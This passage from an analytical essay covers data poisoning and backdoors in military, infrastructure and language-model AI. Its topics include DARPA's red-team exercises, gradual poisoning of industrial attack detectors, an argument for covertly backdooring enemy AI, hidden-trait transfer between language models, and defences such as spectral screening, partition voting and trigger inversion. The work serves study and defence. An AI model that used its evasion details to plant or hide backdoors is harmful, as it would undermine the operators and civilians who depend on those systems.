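An enemy may also be able to poison such a classifier without touching any files. Armies have few pictures of foreign equipment, and many of those come from watching exercises and parades. Suppose a country fits the same conspicuous reflector to its tanks whenever it knows satellites are overhead. Analysts would label the pictures correctly, but the classifier might learn to rely on the reflector. The country could then remove the reflectors in wartime to make the tanks harder to recognise. This reverses the usual backdoor, because the trigger is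 the absence of a signal.

Hershkovitz lists missed enemy forces and fire on friendly troops among the possible results of poisoning. He considers satellites a special problem because their reports are hard to verify on site, so a poisoned classifier might shape assessments for months. Data from a second satellite or a ground radar can contradict the first satellite's, provided that it doesn't go through the same poisoned model, so Hershkovitz goes too far in writing that redundant sensors can't check the classifier.

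### Drones, ground vehicles and the SABER exercises

DARPA is running a programme called SABER to find out how well attacks on military AI work outside the laboratory. Bastian (2025), the US Army lieutenant colonel in charge of it, sets out the plan in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*.

Bastian identifies eight points where an enemy could attack a battlefield AI system. Four involve poisoning or triggers: staging scenes for the sensors that collect training data, breaking into the database, altering the model directly, and showing a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch to the finished system. An enemy could also interfere with the sensors, corrupt the data they send in transit, degrade the feed to the deployed model, or query the model to extract information about it. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution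 of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that earlier work had focused too heavily on the model and neglected the rest of the system.

SABER's core is a red team, a group that plays the enemy. It combines physical tricks, attacks on the AI, hacking and electronic warfare. In one nine-month exercise it will attack a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain, and the main measure is how far the vehicle's average speed drops. A second exercise of the same length uses a drone with rotors, which has to complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without human control. Each exercise includes four experiments, and the red team is supposed to improve between them. DARPA scores its effectiveness with this formula:

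R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T is the normalised time needed to produce the attack, C is its normalised cost, and the θ values are weights that add up to one. A high R means the red team did a lot of damage quickly and at low cost.

Take a vehicle that normally averages 20 km/h and manages 10 km/h under attack, so P is 0.5. If T and C are also 0.5 and all three weights are equal, R is 2. DARPA's goal for the last experiment is a 40% improvement on the starting score, or 2.8 in this example. If the team couldn't work any faster or more cheaply, it would have to slow the vehicle to about 1.4 km/h. (For the drone, Bastian's slides pair the mission's failure rate with its success rate, which would make P rise as the attack got better. DARPA presumably means to compare success with and without the attack.)

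SABER will probably reveal more about attacks on finished systems than about poisoning. The exercises use vehicles and drones that companies have already developed, and the red team mainly interferes with what those machines perceive. A backdoor planted years earlier would also score badly on T because of the delay, although a state planning far ahead might accept that.

Results may also take a while. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports a $3.9 million SABER contract awarded in February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced its own two-year, $4 million contract for work that includes physical attacks and field tests. That work should run into 2028.

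### Decision-support systems and mixed sources

Decision-support systems collect information from many sources, summarise it and recommend what to do. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says a US Army corps used one such system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also helped choose targets and weapons in the US campaign that began in February 2026. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or over 340 a day. At that pace, staff can't spend long questioning any single recommendation.

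These systems depend heavily on outside material. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes how Maven draws on external data models and runs on Amazon's cloud. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that such systems usually work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to mix secret intelligence with commercial and open sources. This gives people with no access to a secret network some influence over a system that uses secret data.

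Much of that influence would come through retrieval rather than training. For example, an enemy could plant a false shipping record for the system to look up. A base model could also arrive with a backdoor, perhaps from a supplier with hidden loyalties. The trigger might be the name of a ship or town that an analyst would type during routine work.

IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that failures in these systems can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human formally remains in control.

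In 2026 a chatbot's error, with no reported tampering, nearly led to an armed boarding of a Chinese ship. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that US forces prepared to intercept the ship in the Middle East because intelligence indicated that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

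The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation. Homeland Security News Wire gives the ship's supposed destination as Iran, but NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not specify a destination.

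The formatting seems to have mattered as much as the original error, because it made a chatbot's mistake look like any other intelligence report. Officials didn't need to know why the chatbot was wrong to catch the mistake. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military had no common guidelines for catching them.

### How a plant's attack detector can be shifted

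In a waterworks or factory, sensors send readings to a small computer called a programmable logic controller, which operates the pumps and valves. A separate detector, trained on readings from normal operation, checks for signs of an attack.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied detectors that use an autoencoder. This is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the original. After training on normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and strange ones badly. The detector raises an alarm if

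min over the time window [ max over the sensors |reading − reconstruction| ] > τ

The maximum is the error of the worst-reconstructed sensor at each moment. The minimum means that this error must stay above the threshold τ for the whole time window, so a brief spike doesn't set off the alarm.

The attacker in the study controls one or more sensors. He might replace a sensor, reprogram it or send false data down its cable, but he can't get into the control room's network. The controller and the detector both receive his false readings. For example, he could report that a full tank is nearly empty, so the controller keeps pumping until the tank overflows. Spare sensors are weak protection because they usually share the location, safeguards and supplier of the ones they back up.

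A detector that hasn't been poisoned would notice such a reading, so the attacker has to poison it through its regular retraining. Operators can't simply stop retraining. Kravchik and colleagues cite an experiment in which one testbed's readings drifted so much that a detector trained on older data became useless. They assume that operators retrain only on readings that didn't set off an alarm, so the attacker has to change the readings in small steps.

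A much simpler detector shows how this works. It stores one number, m, the average reported water level, and raises an alarm if a reading is more than 10 cm away from m. The normal level is 100 cm, and the attacker wants the detector to accept 40 cm. He starts by reporting 92 cm, which passes. If the new readings make up half of the data at the next retraining, then

new m = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 92 = 96

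Next he reports 88 cm, and m falls to 92. It keeps falling by 4 cm with each retraining. After 13 retrainings in all, m is 48, and the detector accepts a reading of 40 cm. If new readings made up only a tenth of the data, he would need 63 retrainings. With weekly retraining, the attack would take three months in the first case and more than a year in the second.

After this attack, the detector treats the true normal level as an anomaly, so it will raise a false alarm as soon as the attacker stops. No value of m can make it accept both 40 cm and 100 cm, because it accepts a band only 20 cm wide. An autoencoder can, in principle, learn several patterns as normal. Kravchik and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the retrained detector misses the planned sabotage and still accepts ordinary readings. The poison must also stay below the alarm threshold.

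They tried two ways of finding suitable false readings. One moves gradually from normal readings towards those of the planned attack. The other works backwards through the training process to estimate how changing the false readings would alter the finished detector.

Two 2020 papers from the same group report different results. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, February 2020) found that the methods worked only for a small set of attack types and sizes. On SWaT, a popular dataset from a water-treatment testbed, the detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. In December, Kravchik and Shabtai, with Biggio as a co-author, reported that both methods were effective on synthetic and real-world data. Success probably depends a lot on the detector's settings and on how far the attacker needs to move the readings.

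In both papers, the attacker knew everything about the detector, including its weights and when it would be retrained. The researchers argue that this is realistic for state attackers, who often target industrial systems. Even with this knowledge, the attacker in the February study couldn't hide any of the ten SWaT attacks. An attacker who had to guess the threshold and the retraining schedule would presumably do no better.

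The attacker also risks being discovered during the weeks of poisoning, a problem the simple example leaves out. The controller acts on the false readings, so pumps run at odd times and the real water level changes. An engineer walking past the tank might notice the change before the detector flags it.

### Power grids and computer networks

Grid operators forecast demand to schedule enough generation. According to Hershkovitz, if a poisoned forecast is too low, the grid may not have enough power during a heat wave. If it is too high, surplus generation can disturb frequency and voltage until equipment shuts itself down. He offers both as scenarios and gives no measured success rates.

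A backdoor would suit this purpose better than a general error. Suppose a grid needs 10,000 MW at its peak and keeps 800 MW in reserve. A forecast that is always 3% too low leaves a gap of 300 MW, which the reserve covers, and engineers would soon notice the constant bias. A forecast that is accurate on ordinary days but 10% too low in extreme heat leaves a gap of 1,000 MW, more than the reserve can cover. Unpoisoned models also tend to make large errors in record heat because they have few examples to learn from, so investigators might not suspect sabotage.

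The weather would supply this trigger, so the attacker wouldn't have to, but he couldn't choose the date. Operators also revise their forecasts during the day and can often buy extra power. A bad forecast is therefore more likely to cause a blackout if something else goes wrong.

Attack detectors in a power grid face much the same danger as those in a waterworks. Kravchik and colleagues note that the organisers of a real-world attack-and-defence exercise for smart grids also assumed that sensors might be malicious. But a false measurement is harder to hide in a grid, because the power flowing into a substation has to match the power flowing out. An attacker might have to falsify measurements at several places at once to keep them consistent.

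Network intrusion detectors are easier to reach because they learn from recorded traffic, and anyone who can send traffic to the network can add to the recording. Kravchik and Shabtai describe an earlier study by Madani and colleagues of a network detector that also used an autoencoder. The attacker in that study had no knowledge of the detector's internals and gradually added existing malicious samples, labelled as normal, to the training set rather than designing new ones. Hershkovitz adds that an attacker could corrupt threat feeds that many defenders share, which would give all of them the same blind spot.

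He extends the argument to much of the economy. Compromised cars could send false data to a fleet's central navigation model. A poisoned inspection system could let faulty parts into weapons, and a poisoned system for detecting unusual flight paths could miss a real intrusion. Several government agencies might use the same language model, so one backdoor could affect both visa checks and emergency alerts. This last risk seems the most distinctive, because ordinary faults rarely appear in unrelated agencies at once.

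### What the public record holds

According to DARPA's *SABER* programme description, researchers have confirmed the theoretical risk of attacks such as data poisoning, but nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings. None of Hershkovitz's four representative cases is a confirmed poisoning of a military or infrastructure model in service. The cases are the Tay chatbot, the manipulation of Wikipedia and LAION, the Pravda network, and a study of a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

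An absence of public reports is limited evidence of safety. An intelligence service that had poisoned an enemy's targeting system would keep quiet about it. A ministry that had discovered a backdoor might do the same, to protect its reputation or to mislead the attacker. Hershkovitz also warns that the damage would often look like ordinary drift, in which case the victim might never investigate.

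Some of the more alarming accounts have little evidence behind them, however. Hershkovitz cites an essay by Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, among other sources, for many of the military effects he describes. The essay argues for poisoning enemy systems, and its battlefield examples are hypothetical.

Simulated attacks differ from real ones. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that in most demonstrations, researchers had complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings. Bastian adds that most academic work ignores attacks that someone could carry out physically, and tests single models instead of whole systems. In the field, a trigger may be muddy, badly lit or out of view. A second sensor may give a different reading from the poisoned one, and a plant may have fallback controls that don't use AI.

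But real systems also have weaknesses that simulations leave out. They have more suppliers, cables and databases, and their operators are often tired or in a hurry. An attacker may also combine methods, for example by jamming a drone's radio link so that the drone has to rely on a poisoned vision model. Poisoning could therefore succeed more or less often in a war than in the laboratory.

### Poisoning an enemy's models

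In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Conti calls for the United States to secretly poison the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia so that, for example, their drones misidentify American vehicles. The essay appeared on a blog run by the Lieber Institute, which is part of the US Military Academy at West Point, but the views are Conti's own.

Conti bases his legal case on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action. Such operations need a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress, but they don't require a war, so agencies could plant backdoors before one starts. He thinks an engineer working secretly for the United States inside the enemy's programme would have the best chance of success, though this would also be the most difficult and dangerous method.

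He then applies three principles from the law of armed conflict, though he accepts that they don't legally bind such an operation in peacetime. Distinction means that agencies should poison only systems with a military purpose. Proportionality means that they should design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, which limits harm to civilians. Military necessity requires a concrete advantage, which he expects because the enemy would make worse decisions and trust its AI less.

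Title 50 determines who in Washington can approve an operation, but not whether international law allows one state to plant a backdoor in another's systems in peacetime. The essay makes a reasonable case that US law could accommodate such operations, though it doesn't establish that poisoning is a lawful method of war in general.

In applying distinction, Conti also leaves out the people whom the poisoned system may go on to attack. A targeting model that no longer recognises American vehicles may also become worse at telling military vehicles from buses. Conti admits that an enemy might keep using a faulty system, and that a misfire could cause physical destruction. A narrow trigger would reduce this danger, but attackers can't always make triggers narrow. In speech-recognition experiments by Krčo and colleagues, for example, other people who sounded like the target sometimes set off the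 backdoor.

Whether the poison spreads to civilians depends largely on how the attacker delivers it. An insider might confine it to one military laboratory, but poison in a public dataset or a popular base model could reach hospitals, banks and the attacker's own forces. Homeland Security News Wire warns that a service that wants only to fool a targeting system may also cause economic losses and civilian harm. Conti himself says the United States is particularly vulnerable to retaliation in kind because its armed forces rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

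Discovering a backdoor could also lead to escalation. A government that found one in its targeting system wouldn't know how many others there were, or whether the attacker had planted it as a contingency or for an imminent war. It might retaliate, or decide to strike while its remaining systems worked. If a corrupted system killed civilians, Conti expects that the enemy might blame the United States, especially if it found evidence of interference.

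Two of the benefits he hopes for, surprise and a loss of enemy confidence, are also hard to obtain together. A backdoor can surprise the enemy only while the enemy trusts the model. To lose that trust, the enemy has to suspect tampering, and it then has every reason to retrain or replace the model.

The attacker has little control over where a backdoor spreads before it is used. The enemy may copy the poisoned weights into another weapon, sell the system to an ally or adapt it for civilian traffic cameras. The attacker could not warn the new users without revealing what it had done.

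## Screening training data and limiting the influence of poison

A developer who controls the training data can try to remove poison before training, and can train in a way that limits the effect of any that remains.

Developers of language models already filter web text for quality. They extract the main text from each page, identify the language, discard pages that break simple rules about length, punctuation or repetition, and delete near-copies. These steps stop crude poisoning attempts. If an attacker posted the same page 250 times, deduplication would leave one copy. But an attacker can vary the wording to avoid this, and the other filters check a document's form rather than its content.

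*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on Poison Fountain, a service that generates deliberately faulty text and code. Website owners who oppose AI can redirect AI companies' crawlers to it. About 98% of the 2,000 responses the researchers collected were unique, so removing exact copies would have filtered out few of them. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of the code documents they checked, such as broken logic or misused functions. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to submit about 267.

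The filters did better against another tool, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. But a trivial formatting change raised the share of its output that got past the filters from 16.4% to 91.9%. Language models were poor substitutes for human reviewers. When six models applied the same written criteria to the Poison Fountain documents, their agreement with the human labels was between 0.16 and 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92.

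Common Crawl already contains 564 distinct documents from such tools, 14 of them from Poison Fountain. The faulty documents do not amount to a backdoor, because they contain no trigger and the researchers did not train a model on them. But the researchers also ran three published poisoning datasets through the filters, and the poisoned examples passed about as often as the clean originals.

### Looking inside the network

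A trigger may be inconspicuous in a picture, but a backdoored network has to detect it. In 2018, Tran, Li and Mądry, in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find the poisoned examples. They first trained a network on the suspect data. For each training picture, they recorded the activity of a late layer, a list of numbers known as the picture's features. They then gave every picture a score, working through one class at a time:

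score = ((r − r̄) · v)²

Here r stands for the picture's features and r̄ for their average across its class. The vector v is the top singular direction, along which the features vary most around that average. A high score means the picture lies far from the average in that direction. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring pictures and retrained the network from scratch.

Mislabelled pictures with a trigger tend to stand out because their features form a separate group. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and the two groups' averages are a distance Δ apart, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. Suppose the clean features have a variance of 1 along that line and 3 in their most variable direction, which reflects the background. With ε = 0.1 and Δ = 8, the gap adds 5.76, bringing the variance along the line to 6.76. This is more than 3, so v, the direction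 of greatest variance, points from the clean group towards the poisoned one. Clean pictures then score about 1.6 on average and poisoned ones about 53.

With only 0.1% of the class poisoned, the gap adds just 0.064. The top direction now follows the background, and the scores no longer reflect the trigger. Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the groups if

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. At 10% poison, a gap of about 8σ is enough. At 0.1%, the guarantee requires about 77σ, though the method may work with less.

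The experiments used CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures added to a class of 5,000. In most experiments, the method removed nearly all the poison. In one of the weaker results, 57 of 250 aeroplanes labelled as birds remained. Even so, retraining cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% error of a network with no backdoor.

The method also deletes many clean pictures. The defender has to guess the largest number of poisoned pictures a class might contain, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a guess of 250, it would delete 3,750 pictures from CIFAR-10's ten classes. At least 3,500 of those, or 7% of the original training set, would be clean.

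Poison that doesn't form a separate group can escape detection. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label attack in which the poisoned pictures' features lie among those of the target class. The researchers told the defence which class to search and let it flag 135 of 800 pictures. The 800 included 100 poisoned pictures, but in most tests the defence found none of them. Picking 135 pictures at random would have caught about 17.

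Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues also proposed in 2018, uses similar features but sorts each class into two groups. An unusually small group may consist of poisoned pictures. But the algorithm can also split clean data in two, so the defender has to decide whether the smaller group of pictures labeled "tank" contains a trigger or just shows tanks from behind.

Both methods require the defender to train a model on the suspect data first, which is expensive if the model is large. They also compare examples that share a label, and ordinary pretraining text has no labels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) does apply the spectral method to code models.

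### Tracing a bad output to its source

If a model in service produces something suspicious, investigators may want to know which training examples taught it to do so. The most direct test would be to delete one example, retrain the model and see whether the output changes, but this would take a separate training run for every example. A cheaper estimate uses gradients:

influence of example i ≈ Σ η (g_i · g_bad)

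Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on training example i, g_bad is the gradient of the loss on the bad output, and η is the learning rate. The sum runs over copies of the model saved at different stages of training. A positive result means training on the example made the bad output more likely. The same kind of product as the one in brackets predicts whether fine-tuning will preserve a backdoor.

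This still takes a great deal of storage or computation for a large language model. The 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues trained saw 260 billion tokens, or about 155 million documents if the average document was as long as their poisoned ones. One gradient for a model of this size takes 26 GB at 16 bits per number, so storing one for every document would take about 4 million terabytes. Investigators could recompute the gradients instead, but for each saved copy of the model this would take roughly as much computation as a complete pass through the training data. They can reduce the work by compressing the gradients or by first narrowing down the candidates with a text search. Hershkovitz describes forensic attribution as immature and costly.

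Tracing also has to start from a bad output, and a dormant backdoor doesn't produce one. Tran and colleagues make a similar point about influence functions, an older tracing method, which don't directly apply to backdoors because ordinary inputs cause no errors. Even after an incident, each poisoned document may appear to have had little influence. If an attacker planted 500 documents where 250 would have been enough, deleting any one of them would change almost nothing. A ministry that bought only the finished weights would have no training data to search.

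### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can also limit the harm from poison without finding it. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into separate parts and trained one classifier on each. All the classifiers vote on the class of a new picture, and the class with the most votes is the final prediction.

A simple calculation on each training example, such as adding up its pixel values, determines which part it goes into. The result depends only on that example, so inserting poison can't move other examples to a different part. A poisoned picture is therefore used to train only one classifier and can change at most one vote, whatever it contains.

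Suppose that there are 250 classifiers, of which 180 vote "soldier", 60 vote "civilian" and 10 vote for other classes. "Soldier" leads by 120 votes. Each inserted example can at worst turn one "soldier" vote into a "civilian" vote, which cuts the lead by two. So the number of insertions the result can survive is

(180 − 60) / 2 = 60

After 60 insertions, the vote could be tied at 120 each. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of whichever class comes first in a fixed list, so the guarantee covers 60 insertions if "soldier" comes first and 59 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part.

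The guarantee also applies to a training set that may already contain poison. The operator can count the votes on a new picture and calculate how many poisoned examples it would have taken to change the answer. If the set contains fewer than that, the same procedure would have given the same answer without the poison, though that answer could still be wrong.

The guarantee applies to any input, including pictures that carry a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool classifiers trained on clean data. For example, voting would not help if the patch on a soldier's uniform were large enough to hide the fatigues.

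Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. The guarantee in the table is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test pictures are still provably classified correctly. The last column gives the total training time for all the classifiers on one graphics processor.

| Data | Classifiers | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Guarantee | Training time |
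|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

On CIFAR-10, 250 classifiers guarantee half of the pictures against only five changes, so a vote of 180 to 60 would be unusually decisive. Adding classifiers raises the theoretical limit, which is half their number, but leaves each one with less data to learn from. Going from 50 to 250 on CIFAR-10 lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee because the weaker classifiers disagreed more often. Tran and colleagues' ordinary networks, which had a different design, were about 92% to 93% accurate on the same data.

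The method loses much less accuracy if the developer trusts the pictures and worries only about the labels, as when a contractor labels an army's own photographs. All the classifiers can then learn general features from the full set of unlabelled pictures, and the developer divides only the labels among them. With 250 classifiers on CIFAR-10, this version was 90.3% accurate and guaranteed that changing up to 124 training labels would not alter its answers for half of the test pictures.

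*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by using each example to train several classifiers, assigned by a fixed scheme. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If the conjecture is correct and the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from their data, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, which may leave little room for improvement.

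The same reasoning helps explain why the method hasn't carried over to large language models, which need huge amounts of text. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would require at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them would leave 520 million each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, while the full dataset would be enough for one with 13 billion. The developer would also have to run all 500 models to produce each word of an answer. Their votes would often be split, since many different words can reasonably come next in a sentence.

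A developer could split only the fine-tuning data, fine-tune a model on each part, and have the models vote on a simple question, such as whether a message is urgent. This is more practical, but the guarantee wouldn't cover the pretrained model they all started from, which might already contain a backdoor.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Screening usually relies on poisoned data containing something related to the behaviour it teaches. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that data can teach a behaviour without containing anything related to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. This matters because developers often train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written.

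van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. A control student trained on lists from a teacher that had received no such instruction. When the researchers asked both students for their favourite animal, the first was often much more likely to name the teacher's.

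The effect was sometimes very large. With the model Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet the teachers' data looked almost identical to the control data. A simple classifier did barely better than guessing at telling a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control lists (ROC-AUC 0.53).

But the effect was far from universal. Students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Ministral, a French model, hardly responded to any of the traits. The training also cut the share of Qwen's answers to the animal question that properly named one animal from about 99% to 50%. A tester would probably notice this drop without knowing the cause.

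In the original experiments, the trait mostly failed to pass between different kinds of model. The usual explanation is that the teacher and student must start from the same base model. Two copies of one model encode "panda" and "387" in the same weights, so training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers can also change what it says about pandas. In a different model, "panda" and "387" may not be connected in this way.

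Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on the method of fine-tuning. It appeared when they trained a low-rank adapter, was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the training prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The model's original rate was 8.9%. These results make subliminal learning seem an unreliable method of attack, but they don't rule it out. Adapters are very common, and an operator may well use the same system prompt in training and in service. Nief and colleagues also couldn't examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, on which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably.

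Ordinary language seems to carry traits further than numbers do. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a teacher's faithful paraphrases of other texts. A teacher with a preference for dolphins raised its student's preference for them by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the texts explicitly contradicted the preference. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which natural-language data carried a trait between models with different architectures. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues also passed hidden preferences between model families, including from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so using a teacher with a different base model is not a complete defence.

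A developer therefore can't clear synthetic data just by reading it. The developer also has to know which model wrote the data and test that model for unwanted traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that detects and blocks subliminal transfer without harming performance on the intended task. The main evidence comes from animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter model, so it is too early to rely on the method to keep a hidden loyalty out of a military system.

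### False alarms in a real corpus

Draganov and colleagues also tested how well filters could clean fine-tuning data. Two filters, one that counted unusual words and one that used a language model as a judge, each caught every example of an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger word. No filter caught more than 6% of the examples with hidden preferences, even when the researchers gave the judge an exact description of the attack. The filters flagged clean data about as often. After activation clustering or spectral signatures had removed suspicious examples, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the attacker's choice in 30% to 78% of its answers.

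The main experiments were a hard test for methods that look for outliers, because all of the data was poisoned and there was no clean majority to compare with. Unlike in the 250-document experiment, the attack's strength depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. The attack is therefore a greater danger from a company that supplies a whole synthetic dataset than from an outsider who slips in a few examples.

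Small amounts of poison are hard to find too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned examples that resembled ordinary contributions. In most configurations, they detected none of the poisoned examples.

A more sensitive filter would catch more poison but also flag more clean data. A filter that caught all the poison but wrongly flagged 5% of clean examples would raise about 2,600 false alarms in a fine-tuning set of 52,000 examples, the size that Draganov and colleagues used. A person who spent 30 seconds on each could check them in about three working days. In a pretraining set of 155 million documents, the same filter would raise about 7.7 million false alarms, or roughly 31,000 for every poisoned document if there were 250. Checking those at that pace would take one person more than 30 years of full-time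 work. For even half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.00016%. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) warns of the same problem in screening the documents that a chatbot looks up.

Developers can delete everything the filter flags instead of reviewing it. Losing 5% of a web crawl would probably do little harm, since quality filters already discard much more. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, so a filter that caught only 60% of the poison might have stopped it, unless the attacker had planted more to compensate.

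Automatic deletion is riskier for a small, specialised dataset. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested a filter for captioned pictures on data that contained no poison. The filter removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they all came from one source, but 20% when the researchers mixed sources. Military datasets often combine several sensors and suppliers, and their most unusual examples may be the only pictures of a rare vehicle or of a familiar one in snow. A filter that deletes these pictures could leave the classifier unable to recognise what they show.

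## Testing a finished model for a backdoor

A buyer who receives only a model's weights can't screen the training data and has to test the model itself. *TrojAI*, IARPA's page on its detection programme, states the programme's goal as software that can quickly and accurately find a backdoor in a fully developed AI before anyone deploys it.

Ordinary evaluation can't detect a backdoor because it measures only accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and there are too many possible trigger phrases to find the right one by guessing. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 3 × 10²² five-token phrases. Trying them all at a million phrases a second would take about a billion years.

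Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built roughly 800 backdoored language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for others to test detectors on. The models' average accuracy on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of matching models fine-tuned without poison. Scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, shifted by up to 10% in models with backdoors that changed the tone of their answers. The researchers suggest watching for such shifts, but this requires a clean copy of the model for comparison, which they assume the auditor doesn't have.

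### Searching backwards for the trigger

Trigger inversion starts from the output and searches for an input pattern that produces it. Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Neural Cleanse, in 2019 for image classifiers. Making a clean classifier call every vehicle a bulldozer would require changing a large part of each picture, but a small patch is enough if an attacker has planted a trigger for "bulldozer".

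For each class y*, the software looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise

Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), y*) + λ·|m|

The sum runs over a set of clean pictures x, and f and L are again the model and the loss. At each pixel, m lies between 0, which leaves the picture alone, and 1, which replaces it with the pattern. The first term is small when the model assigns all the altered pictures to class y*. In the second, |m| is the total area of the mask, and λ sets how heavily large masks are penalised. An image model's output changes smoothly with its input pixels, so the software can use the gradient to find a good m and Δ, much as training uses it to adjust weights.

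The search always finds some pattern for every class, so the method then checks whether one of them is suspiciously small. Take a classifier for ten types of vehicle, with the following mask areas in pixels:

16, 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110

The median is 99. The distances from it have a median of 5, which statisticians call the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is therefore

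|16 − 99| / (1.4826 × 5) ≈ 11.2

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2. None of the other nine classes has an index as high as 1.5. The test needs a reasonable number of classes. With only two, as in the soldier classifier, both masks are equally far from the median, so both always have an index of 0.67, even if one covers three pixels and the other covers half the picture.

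People may not recognise the recovered pattern. Reese and colleagues describe FEUD, a tool that uses an image generator to make these patterns clearer. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. With FEUD's pictures, 92% recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 3% recognised an apple and 5% the texture of elephant skin, both worse than guessing. FEUD still had the second-best average among the entrants.

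### Why the search is harder in text

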